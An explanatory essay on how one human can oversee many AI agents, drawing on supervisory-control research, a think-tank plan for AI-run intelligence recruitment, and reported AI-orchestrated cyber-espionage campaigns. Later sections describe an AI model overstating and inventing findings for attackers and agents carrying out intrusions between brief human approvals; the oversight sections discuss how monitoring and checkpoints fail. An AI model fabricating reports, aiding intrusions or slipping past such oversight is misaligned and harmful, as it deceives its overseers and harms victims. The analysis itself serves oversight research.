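# Centaur teams of case officers and AI agents: how human oversight scales when one person supervises many automated systems

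## What it means to supervise many AI agents

A centaur team is a person and one or more AI systems that divide a task between them. In the teams that intelligence services now plan, the person is a case officer, who finds, recruits and handles human sources. The AI systems take over part of that work, such as the long exchanges of messages before a recruitment. Drone units, robotaxi companies and software firms all have some version of one person supervising many automated systems, and engineers were already writing about the problems of this arrangement in the early 1980s.

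An officer who supervises ten AI agents in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each. With a hundred agents, that falls to under five minutes, and with five hundred, to under one, even if the officer sets aside no time for meetings or thinking. The software doesn't have this limit. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, envisages AI that manages hundreds of early conversations with possible sources at the same time. As the number of conversations grows, the officer either spends less time on each or reads only some of them and relies on software to choose which.

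### Case officers, assets and AI agents

The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* lists five tasks for a case officer: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling foreigners who have access to intelligence. Spotting means noticing a person with useful access, and assessing means working out whether and why that person might cooperate. Developing means slowly building a relationship before asking for anything. Handling covers everything after the person agrees, including keeping them safe. Mistakes largely harm the source, who, as the CIA (2018) points out in a list of myths about itself, may lose a job or a family, go to prison, or in some cases face execution.

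The word "agent" is ambiguous here. In the CIA's usage, an agent is a person who spies on their own country, roughly the same as an "asset", and the agency's own employees are officers, never agents. In computing, an agent is a program. "An officer with forty agents" could therefore mean someone who runs forty human spies or someone who supervises forty programs. The safest usage is "asset" for the human source and "AI agent" for the program.

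A language model on its own only produces text, and it is mostly the software around it that makes it an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the loop that turns text into action. The model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out (runs a search, sends a message, edits a file), and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. The paper calls this software the harness and treats an agent as a combination of model, harness, environment and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. This view is useful for thinking about supervision because most of the controls are in the harness, including the passwords, the spending limits, the logs and the points at which the system must stop for approval.

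Zhu and Cai also warn that a takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control. They add that a popular measure of AI progress, the length of task (in human working time) that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, does not show how long that system can safely run unattended.

### Centaurs in chess

This use of "centaur" comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best-known player, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and wondered what would happen if people and machines played as partners. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls the first attempt, a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player had a PC beside the board. Kasparov called the format "Advanced Chess"; History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* also gives the names "Freestyle" and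 "Centaur". Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. He thought the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics, which is plausible, though six games are too few to settle it.

The better-known result came in 2005, at an online chess tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Human-computer teams beat the strongest computers playing alone, and two American amateurs with three computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their win to process, because they were very good at steering their programs towards the positions that deserved a deep look. In an interview on chess24 (2017), he still thought that a person with a set of programs could beat the best single program, depending on the operator, though he did not count himself among the good operators.

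As engines improved, centaurs survived longest in correspondence chess, where players take days over a move and the rules allow engines. Edwards (2023), writing in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* as the newly crowned world champion, is gloomy about the game. Hans Berliner, an early champion, won the title with a score of +12, while Edwards won with +2, including one win that came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a win. Edwards thinks a human player's main remaining hope is to find manoeuvres within a fixed pawn structure that are too long for the engine to foresee.

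These draws show how small the human partner's contribution can become. They don't quite show that it is zero, since both sides have much the same engines and neither side blunders. The chess evidence has another gap that matters more for case officers. A chess centaur worked on one game, and the person approved every move, so the León games didn't test how many boards one person could supervise.

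### Supervisory control

Engineers called the officer's role in such a team "supervisory control" well before anyone spoke of centaurs. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define it as work in which a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, then monitors it and adjusts it from time to time, while the computer runs the process directly through its own sensors and machinery. Their examples are power plants, aircraft and military command systems. They compare the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff, a description that overstated what computers could do in 1984 but is fair now.

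The engineer Thomas Sheridan later broke the job into six functions. In his version in *Automation*, the supervisor plans, programs the machine, monitors it, diagnoses problems, intervenes and learns from experience. Not all of this work grows with the number of machines. An officer can plan an approach and write its instructions once for a hundred identical AI agents, but diagnosis and intervention mostly happen one agent at a time.

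How hard software is to monitor depends on what it does when nobody responds. Software with a human *in* the loop waits for approval before it acts, while software with a human *on* the loop acts unless someone stops it, an arrangement also known as management by exception. When systems wait, one person can divide their attention among many of them. In Hamburg in 1985, Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game, walking from board to board for more than five hours, or roughly ten minutes per machine. He could do this because each computer waited for him to come back. He would not have had the same result if the machines had been free to move again while he was at other boards.

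When AI agents must wait for approval, they can work only as fast as the officer can review their requests. Suppose each agent sends ten requests a day and each takes two minutes to review properly. Twenty-four agents then fill the officer's eight-hour day. The officer may be tempted to approve faster. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who see prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve. Approval can then become little more than a formality, even though a human is still nominally in the loop. Putting the human on the loop removes the wait, but silence then counts as permission, even when the officer is silent because they are tired or absent.

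### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the remaining tasks, which tend to be the rare and difficult ones. Meanwhile, the operator's skills fade without use. When the operator does have to step in, something has usually gone wrong already, so the work takes more skill than usual even though the operator is out of practice. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

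An officer also needs to know what is going on before stepping in. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An officer whom the software calls into conversation number 140 has no such time to prepare. The exchange may go back weeks, and the person at the other end is waiting for a reply.

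Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Automatic alarms therefore have to take over the monitoring, and someone must then notice when an alarm has failed. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it makes them faster, and using more factors, than people can. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the computer was given the job because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear which decision should prevail when the two differ.

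Bainbridge's argument about skill applies to AI agents better than the half-hour figure does. She was writing about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, and the half-hour figure concerns watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Reading a stream of chat transcripts is a different task, tiring for other reasons. Mitchell and colleagues apply the skill argument directly to AI agents, though theirs is a position paper and they describe the evidence as still emerging. Bainbridge's remark about generations seems especially relevant to espionage. The first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills that their successors could not be expected to have. Similarly, the first officers to supervise AI-run approaches will have recruited assets in person, but it is less obvious where the officers after them will learn to tell when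 a conversation has gone wrong.

### Span of control

In management theory, a manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to that manager. Attempts to set a limit on it predate computers. Generals had rules of thumb, and the British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote in 1921 that one person can effectively manage between three and six others, with fewer at the top of an organisation. In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to give the rule a theoretical basis in an essay later reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937).

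Graicunas argued that managers underestimate their load because they count people when they should count relationships. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them singly (two relationships). He also deals with Dick in Harry's presence and Harry in Dick's (two more), and he has to keep in mind what each thinks of the other (another two). That makes six for a staff of two. For *n* subordinates there are:

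- *n* direct relationships with individuals;
- *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships between subordinates, counted in both directions;
- *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1) group relationships, because each subordinate can appear in that many different groups with at least one colleague.

With *n* subordinates, the total number of relationships is *n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1). That gives 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five and 5,210 for ten. Graicunas thought the increase from 44 to 100 explained why an executive should hesitate before adding a fifth subordinate. He recommended a maximum of five, and most probably only four.

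The formula counts relationships correctly, but it doesn't establish the limit. Graicunas assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group ones, which are exactly the numbers that four subordinates produce. He also gave a second method that counts each pair and each group as one relationship, which reduces the total for ten subordinates from 5,210 to 1,068. Real managers don't behave as if either figure were their workload. In *Span of Control*, Harter reports Gallup survey data in which the average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year before. By the original formula, twelve subordinates would mean 24,708 relationships. But a minority of very large teams pulls the average up, and the median is still about six, the top of Hamilton's range. Harter declines to name a single best number, since it depends on the manager's talent and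 how much other work the manager has.

The most useful part of Graicunas's essay for AI agents is his exception for subordinates whose work is unconnected. The cross and group relationships then matter little, and one person can supervise many more subordinates. A British divisional general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded similar infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. Forty AI agents writing to forty strangers in forty countries resemble those brigades, but the comparison fails if they write to people in the same ministry, who may discuss the messages with each other.

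Even so, a span of control found for human subordinates may not hold for AI agents, because some differences make agents easier to supervise and others make them harder. An officer can copy an agent in seconds, instructions included, so briefing the hundredth takes almost no extra work. An agent can also wait indefinitely. But it acts faster than a person can read, while a human subordinate works at roughly the boss's pace. The copies may also share a flaw. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of multi-agent systems, and it can limit how many agents one officer can supervise. Suppose an officer can deal with five failures a day and supervises a hundred agents, each with a one per cent chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, more than five happen on about one day in 1,900. If all the agents share the same flaw and fail together, the average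 is still one failure a day, but on one day in a hundred the officer faces all hundred at once. Human staff also make correlated mistakes when they share training or a bad order, but they usually differ from one another more than copies of an agent do.

### What "oversight" can mean

Much of the disagreement about how many systems one person can oversee comes from different uses of the word "oversight". Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. In practice, people use the term for keeping the work going, catching errors and answering for the outcome, and these three tasks scale quite differently.

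Keeping the work going means helping agents that get stuck. The officer's workload is the number of agents times how often each needs help times how long the help takes. A hundred agents that each need three minutes of help twice a day would take ten hours, too much for one officer. If each needed help only once a day, they would take five hours, which is feasible. Better software therefore raises the number of agents one person can manage. Researchers who worked with drones turned this reasoning into a formula for that number, which they call fan-out.

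An agent that does not detect its own mistake will not request help, so somebody has to check its work unprompted. An officer who can properly read 40 conversations in a day can read only a tenth of them when there are 400, so if one contains a serious error, a random check has a one in ten chance of finding it. Better software makes errors rarer, but it does not make the officer read faster, and laboratory experiments on automation bias suggest that people check a machine less carefully when it is usually right.

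An organisation can make one officer responsible for four AI agents or four thousand with the same signature, because being responsible takes hardly any time. But as the number of agents grows, the officer knows less about what each one does. If an agent gives away an asset's identity, the officer is responsible on paper, even if they never opened the conversation in which it happened.

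## The plan for one case officer to oversee dozens of AI-run approaches

*The Digital Case Officer*, which SCSP published in September 2025, describes at length the plan for case officers to supervise AI agents. The title refers to the software. SCSP drew on unclassified sources and on workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from AI companies, and tried to look one to three years ahead. The report is a think tank's proposal, though several of the contributors once worked for the CIA.

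SCSP uses two different figures for scale. In describing what the software could do, it mentions "dozens" of early relationships in one place and "hundreds" of conversations in another, and adds that computing resources are the only limit. But it always uses "dozens" for the officer's job, saying that one officer "could oversee dozens of AI-driven development efforts simultaneously". The figures are compatible if several officers share the work, but SCSP doesn't say that it intends this or explain where "dozens" comes from.

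### A working day in 2028

The report opens with a short story that SCSP had a language model write about a case officer in 2028. The officer works with an AI system called MARA, which looks for people who might become sources. One morning it flags a researcher, code-named ALMOND, in a foreign ministry.

| Point in the story | What MARA does | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | Flags ALMOND as a possible source | Reviews the output |
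| First contact | Proposes an approach | **Authorises** it |
| About a week of messages | Writes to ALMOND under a false identity | Nothing that the story mentions |
| ALMOND agrees to keep talking | Passes on the full conversation and its own analysis | **Takes over** the relationship |
| Meeting in person | Sends prompts to a wearable device | Conducts the meeting |
| Contact report | Writes a draft | **Revises** and approves it |
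| A colleague of ALMOND's | Recommends looking into the colleague | **Authorises** research but puts off any contact |
| Odd activity on ALMOND's device | Recommends a short delay | **Accepts** and starts a contingency plan |
| Evening review | Warns of possible manipulation by a hostile AI | **Authorises** a disinformation measure to hide the operation |

The officer in this story is fairly busy, and almost all of her work concerns one person. The story doesn't show what happens when 36 ALMONDs are at different stages and three of them need a decision in the same hour. The officer also agrees with MARA nearly every time. She edits one report and postpones one contact, but never stops a conversation or finds a problem that MARA missed. Fiction isn't evidence of how real officers would behave, but SCSP's picture of supervision going well includes very little disagreement.

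One point in the plan's favour is that the officer takes over after about a week and a handful of exchanges, when the whole conversation still takes only a few minutes to read.

### Reserved decisions and safeguards

SCSP builds its controls on "meaningful human control", a principle from the debate about autonomous weapons. It requires that a system respond to the moral concerns of the people who design and deploy it, and that its actions be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. For SCSP, this means that a human must make at least four kinds of decision:

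- the final selection of a person to target;
- the formal decision to recruit that person;
- the tasking of an asset to do something high-risk;
- any action that carries significant legal, diplomatic or moral risk.

The human is in the loop at these checkpoints, but between them the software may talk to potential sources on its own, while the human is at best "on the loop", monitoring it and able to step in.

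SCSP argues that this is no different from current practice, in which junior case officers need approval from senior ones before they launch an operation. The comparison is only partly right, because a senior officer reviewing a request to recruit someone can question the junior officer, who has met that person and has probably formed a view that never made it into the file. If the request comes from an AI system, there may be no human who has ever spoken to the person.

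The second safeguard is a log of every message, recommendation and action. SCSP suggests that the system also write a short reason for each message, visible to overseers but not to the recipient. These reasons could help an overseer quickly find out why the software changed its approach on a given day, but the model generates them too, and they may not describe what actually produced the message. SCSP concedes that many advanced models are "black boxes" even to their creators and that full explainability may remain out of reach. It also hopes that the reasons will build officers' trust in the AI's judgement. I'd first want to know whether that trust was deserved, since a busy reader might accept a plausible explanation and skip the transcript.

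For each operation, the agency would name a Responsible Officer, who answers for what the AI does. SCSP's examples are a chief of station, who runs a CIA office abroad, and a special agent in charge, who runs an FBI field office. People at that level have a whole office to manage and are unlikely to have read the conversations, so naming them may not secure real accountability. SCSP would also let the CIA run the system for other agencies, including the FBI. The people who understand the software and the people who want the source could then work for different agencies, and SCSP leaves the question of who oversees what to a future agreement between those agencies.

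A second reviewer, the Digital Counterintelligence Officer, would check each operation for signs that a hostile service had detected or manipulated it. Under one of SCSP's recommendations, no recruitment could go ahead unless both this person and a senior officer approved it. SCSP is mostly concerned with outside threats, such as an adversary who breaks into the system to see whom it is talking to. An article in Lawfare argues that counterintelligence methods should also apply to the AI itself. An AI agent in an intelligence workflow has legitimate access and might use it in ways the institution never authorised, as a human insider might, although it has none of the usual human motives for betrayal. If the article is right, the reviewer would have to watch for misuse by the AI as well as outside attacks. SCSP doesn't say how many operations one reviewer would cover.

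Finally, the plan calls for audits. Technical experts would examine training data and logs, an oversight officer could make surprise inspections, and testers would attack the system about every six months and before each major new version. Agencies would also report some figures to their overseers, using a template from SCSP that lists X operations, Y recruitments and Z compliance issues, "all remediated". Overseers couldn't tell from these figures whether supervision was working, because they would need to know what share of the messages a person had read and how often officers overruled the software.

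### What happens between checkpoints

After an officer approves a target, the next decision that SCSP firmly reserves for a person may be the recruitment itself. SCSP imagines that the software could keep a conversation going for months in between, and most of the persuasion would happen then. By the time the officer decides, the target may already trust somebody who doesn't exist, and may have written things that could send them to prison. The officer can still refuse to recruit the target, but this doesn't undo the risk the target has already taken. An officer who agrees to the recruitment takes on responsibility for every promise the software has made.

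SCSP recognises that a machine could manipulate people in ways a decent officer would reject, and gives the examples of exploiting a personal tragedy and pretending to be in love. Such manipulation develops message by message, with no scheduled checkpoint before it. It would fall under the last of the reserved decisions, on significant moral risk, but somebody has to notice that the risk has arisen. In SCSP's design, the officer's console raises an alert when the AI detects something that needs approval. The supervisor therefore relies on the AI under supervision to judge what needs attention, much as Bainbridge's operators relied on their alarms.

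The rules on Americans also depend on detection. SCSP says the agency should delete or mask the records if the AI turns out to have been talking to a US person of no intelligence interest. A person or an automated system has to work that out during an anonymous conversation.

The checkpoint at the start is also weaker than it looks. The officer makes the final selection, but only from people the software has already picked out. The officer can turn down a bad suggestion, but has no way of knowing when the software has ranked a better candidate too low to suggest.

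Training could make all of this worse. SCSP suggests that developers could train the system towards successful recruitments, within constraints, and adjust it using officers' ratings and the eventual results. A system trained this way will get better at bringing people to the point where an officer says yes, so the cases that reach the officer will increasingly look good, whether or not they are. The officers who rate the system may also have read only a fraction of what it wrote.

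I think the best defence of the plan is that the officer should take over early, as in the story. This would remove much of the problem, but also much of the gain in scale, because the officer would have to conduct every conversation they took over. SCSP says the handover should come once there is "a threshold of interest or trust", but doesn't say who sets the threshold. An agency under pressure to produce more recruitments would have a reason to set it late.

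Another option is to add scheduled checkpoints, so that someone reads every conversation once a week. At 15 minutes each, 36 conversations would take nine hours a week, while 300 would take 75. One person may well be able to review dozens of conversations this way, but not hundreds.

SCSP provides nothing firmer than this kind of arithmetic. Its main text and its appendices on foreign rivals and ethics contain no staffing ratio, no limit on the number of conversations per officer, and no test of how much an officer can supervise before missing errors. The ethics appendix describes a duty of care that begins at "the moment of recruitment". SCSP says only a few of the people the software contacts will be receptive, so most of them would never come under that duty.

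SCSP recommends pilot projects that grow gradually, and these could supply the missing evidence. A pilot might give officers 12 conversations, then 24, then 48, with known errors planted in some of them, and count how many errors the officers found. Testing supervisors this way would be just as useful as the software stress tests SCSP asks for.

### What the CIA has said

The CIA's own public statements are much less specific. In April 2025 Lakshmi Raman, then the agency's AI chief, described a future in which all intelligence officers have AI to help them, and said that the agency understands "when it's important to have a human in the loop" (The Washington Times, 2025). Her wording implies that it isn't always important, but she didn't say when it is. At an Amazon Web Services summit in Washington, she asked, "who is taking on the risk or deciding the intent and making the decisions?" (GovCIO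 Media, *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*).

Two other CIA technology leaders gave the usual answer in ClearanceJobs' *What AI Looks Like Inside the CIA* (2026), saying that AI would do the sorting and identify patterns, leaving officers more time for judgement. This division of labour is sensible as long as the sorting doesn't in effect determine the decision before an officer considers it.

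Deputy Director Michael Ellis went further in April 2026, at an event hosted by SCSP. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not do the thinking for them. He predicted that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and officers would manage teams of AI agents. The agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The reported forecast did not specify how many agents each officer would manage.

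An analyst can check an AI coworker's draft before it is used, but an AI agent writing to a foreign official has already acted by the time anyone checks its work. The CIA will therefore learn only a limited amount from its AI coworkers about how many AI agents an officer could safely run in the field.

*Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes replacing the traditional intelligence cycle with a real-time exchange in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at once. In a cycle with separate stages, a person can naturally stop and check the work at the end of each one. If the stages run together, somebody has to design those stops on purpose.

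CIA Director John Ratcliffe's speech of 30 June 2026 was mostly about speed. In the prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), he promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", and said that more officers would have to become as comfortable with code as with human assets. He also said that "only people can decide which path to follow". The speech was about technology in general, so it would be unfair to read it as a policy on sources. But correcting course as you go works best when mistakes come to light quickly and can be reversed, which may not be the case when an asset is exposed.

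Insurance Journal (2026) noted that President Trump's AI memo to defence and national security agencies called for rapid adoption but did not directly specify how much human involvement the use of AI requires. Ellis spoke in public again in September 2026, this time about cyber operations. Otto (2026) reported in *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* that Ellis credited cyber intelligence with helping special forces find and seize the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

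### Whether human handling becomes more valuable

The number of AI agents that a case officer can supervise won't matter for long if AI is about to make human spies obsolete. The Cipher Brief's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World* argues against the columnist David Ignatius's prediction that human spies in the field "will become rare". *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) makes the case at greater length. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, partly as a case officer in Latin America, says the article is about what the profession ought to do and makes few claims about what it does now.

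Mulligan's main argument is that AI will make it cheap for everyone to intercept and analyse data, so nobody will gain much of an advantage that way. The remaining advantage will come from what only a human source can supply, such as a leader's intentions. Mulligan compares this with betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers with data and statistical models made fortunes. Now every serious gambler has the models and the odds already reflect them, so the remaining advantage comes from instinct and other things the models don't capture.

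Mulligan makes two further arguments, which don't depend on the first. One is that AI will produce vast numbers of convincing fakes. If a government hides each real phone call among ten fabricated ones, interception alone can't identify the real one, but an asset inside the building may know which it was. The other is that AI may make electronic messages less secure and less trustworthy, in which case old methods of passing information by hand become useful again.

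A reader could accept all three arguments and still support SCSP's plan, because none of them implies that a human must conduct the early conversations. Mulligan thinks that AI already rivals people at persuasion in some limited settings, and even suggests that an AI system should handle first contact with strangers who walk into a CIA station and offer their services. But the arguments do mean that carrying out the plan badly would do more harm. If each good source is worth more, an agency loses more whenever an unsupervised AI agent frightens one off or exposes one.

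Mulligan's account of persuasion causes more trouble for the plan. When someone sends you a message about whether something is true, you may be persuaded partly by the truth and partly by the skill of the persuasion, and you can't separate the two. As that skill improves, you should let the message change your mind less. Mulligan concludes that it may be rational to trust any communication less if it doesn't happen in person.

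An officer who reads transcripts is in this position. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the people who offer information are genuine, and that 80% of genuine sources write convincingly but only 20% of fabricators do. A convincing transcript then raises the chance that the source is genuine from 50% to 80%. If AI helps the fabricators, so that 60% of them write convincingly, the same transcript raises it only to 57%. Mulligan warns that language models will make fabrication easier to do and harder to detect. The officer would then have more conversations to read and learn less from each one. More meetings in person would help, but SCSP's software can't increase the number an officer can hold.

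Mulligan also points out that if both sides plan with similar software, each can predict the other's choices, and suggests that officers use the tools but still exercise independent, even idiosyncratic, judgement about where and how to operate. An officer who approves the software's recommendation three dozen times a day contributes little of that judgement.

Intelligence work already involves supervising at second hand. *AI and Expertise*, an article the CIA published in September 2026 by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence itself as delegation. Decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service because they can't sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or watch a terrorist group plan an attack. AI agents would add another link to that chain, between the case officer and the source. Unlike a policymaker,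 who can't attend the foreign meeting, the officer could read the whole conversation in the log if there were time.

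## A cyber-espionage campaign run by a few people and many AI agents

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic described a spying operation in which people directed AI agents that did most of the work. The people were hackers seeking data, not case officers recruiting assets, but they divided the work much as SCSP proposes, with software acting on its own between a small number of human decisions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main public record. Anthropic could see much of the operation because the agents ran on its model, Claude.

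Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts. It attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful of them. Some press coverage confused the number targeted with the number breached. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise the most useful reporting on the case, incorrectly reports in its opening line that at least 30 organisations were breached.

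### Who did what

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people supplied the other 10 to 20 per cent. In a shorter summary, Anthropic puts the number of critical human decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per campaign. The main ones were:

- which organisation to target;
- whether to go from studying a network to breaking into it;
- whether to use stolen login details to reach further systems;
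- which data to take and keep.

Anthropic gives two examples of how long people spent on such decisions. In one, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Each time, the operator read the AI's findings and recommendations and approved the next step.

In these examples the operator accounts for only about three to five per cent of the working time, well below Anthropic's 10 to 20 per cent. The difference may come from work that the examples leave out, such as setting up each operation. It may also come from Anthropic's method of inferring the AI's share from the speed, volume and pattern of its activity. Either way, the percentage is a poor measure of who was in charge, because picking the target is the most important decision but takes very little of the work.

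Making the decisions can't have taken long. Six decisions for each of 30 targets would be 180 decisions, and at 20 minutes each they would take one person 60 hours, or a week and a half of work. The total was probably lower, because most of the intrusions failed and wouldn't have reached the later decisions.

The larger human contribution came earlier, in building the framework that coordinated the agents. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people had to do it. In Sheridan's terms, the group did its planning and programming once and then reused the result for every target. Klein thought the same operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Anthropic doesn't say how many operators there were, so the ratio of people to agents is unknown.

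The group's working hours suggest that people still set the pace. According to Klein, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. The agents could have run outside those hours, so the most likely explanation is that they soon reached a point where they needed a person and no one was at work.

### What the operators gave up

Because they stepped back, the operators lost first-hand knowledge of the networks they were in. The AI explored the systems, sorted the stolen material by its likely intelligence value and kept a running record of the operation. An operator could use that record to resume work after a break or pass the work to a colleague. Anthropic has evidence that the group later handed its access to other teams, which may have received a description of a network that no human had examined closely.

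Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

They also gave up control over how conspicuous they were. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for anyone to follow or to judge whether the activity is attracting attention. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. People working by hand would have covered fewer targets but might have stayed hidden longer.

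### Checkpoints when errors are common

An operation can tolerate a high error rate if errors are quick to find and do no harm before someone finds them. Suppose the AI reports ten discoveries, six of them false, and the operator needs five minutes to test each one. The operator wastes half an hour on the false ones but still has four real ones. Many claims in hacking are this easy to check, such as whether a password works.

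A case officer rarely has such a test. An officer may need years to learn whether a foreign official who sounds willing is genuine, and some never find out. The hackers' checkpoints filtered results reasonably well, but SCSP's checkpoints would have to prevent harm to people, which is harder to do in the same few minutes of attention.

Like SCSP's officer, the hackers could judge only what the AI reported to them. Anthropic's evidence about errors covers only false findings. Nobody outside the group knows what the agents missed, and the group may not know either.

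The model's frequent errors may have had one benefit, since they gave the operators a stronger reason to keep checking its output than a more accurate model would have.

### Doubts about the account

Outside researchers objected to the lack of evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. He added that the techniques were all widely available and that existing tools could detect them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. By his account, some defenders did get the indicators, but the private sharing doesn't help anyone outside those agreements verify the story.

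Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but listed information that was missing, including which tasks AI really accelerated, "how often humans had to intervene", and how reliable the outputs were. Working out how many agents an operator can supervise would require this information, and without it the case is still much less informative a year later than it could be.

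The other dispute was about autonomy. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", and TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported suspicions that this played down the human role. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's own diagram where a person checked the AI's output or sent the AI back to work. Klein largely agreed, saying that Claude did not start each new step until a human had reviewed the last one, and that this was why Anthropic had not called the operation fully automatic. The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested, since twenty minutes of review after six hours of machine work is little intervention, but the operation couldn't continue without it.

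Anthropic also corrected its summary the day after publishing it. It had originally written that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI actually made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. No human could match that rate, but the original figure overstated it perhaps a thousandfold.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, argued that a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy would probably have built its own tool rather than use an American company's model, where it was likely to be caught. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. If she is right, the hackers' indifference to detection was deliberate, and the case is weaker evidence of how spies who need to stay hidden would use AI agents.

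Anthropic sells the product in question, and it used the same report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence. Anthropic could also see only what happened on its own system. The reported division of labour still seems broadly right, because Klein describes the human role in a way that fits the written report and concedes most of what the critics said about it. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

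### How the arrangement spread

Whether this one campaign was exaggerated soon mattered less, because other attackers began to work the same way. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the 2025 operating model. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what is typical.

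The human role had shrunk further in some of these operations. A Russian-speaking espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, and in its phishing work the human mainly stepped in to adjust the AI's instructions. A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations, and parts of its research and collection continued while its members were away. The members did hands-on work only against victims inside China, and they were attending to far fewer organisations than the fifty they nominally covered.

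Anthropic also found that criminals who set their agents a general goal and left the details to the AI may very often not have understood the networks they were robbing. Bainbridge expected the second generation of plant operators to supervise work they could not do by hand. Here, the same situation arose within a year.

Governments were slower to report a change in the number of attacks. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. But the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploited weaknesses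 to match the number AI was uncovering.

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency said that the attacks targeted no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. It said the agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, and learned from their failures at once. They were also noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change if developers start to prioritise stealth. It thought that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

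The security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI agents, and its analyst Eric Loui said some of them give the agents little direction. In Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, he recalls an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the agent to find a way in, without saying how, and 90 minutes later it had succeeded. Loui said that when a session goes badly, attackers can start a new one and try again, which had "worked well enough" for many of them.

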